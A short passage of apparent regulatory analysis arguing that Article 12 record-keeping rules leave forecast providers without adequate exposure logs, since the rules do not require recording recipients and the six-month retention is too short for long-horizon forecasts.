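Even a provider that complies with these articles may lack an adequate exposure log. Article 12 does not specifically require a record of every person who received a forecast, or of how likely the service was to show it. The six-month minimum is also too short for many questions. If a service publishes a forecast in January about an event due in December and deletes its logs after six months, it will have no exposure record when the label arrives.
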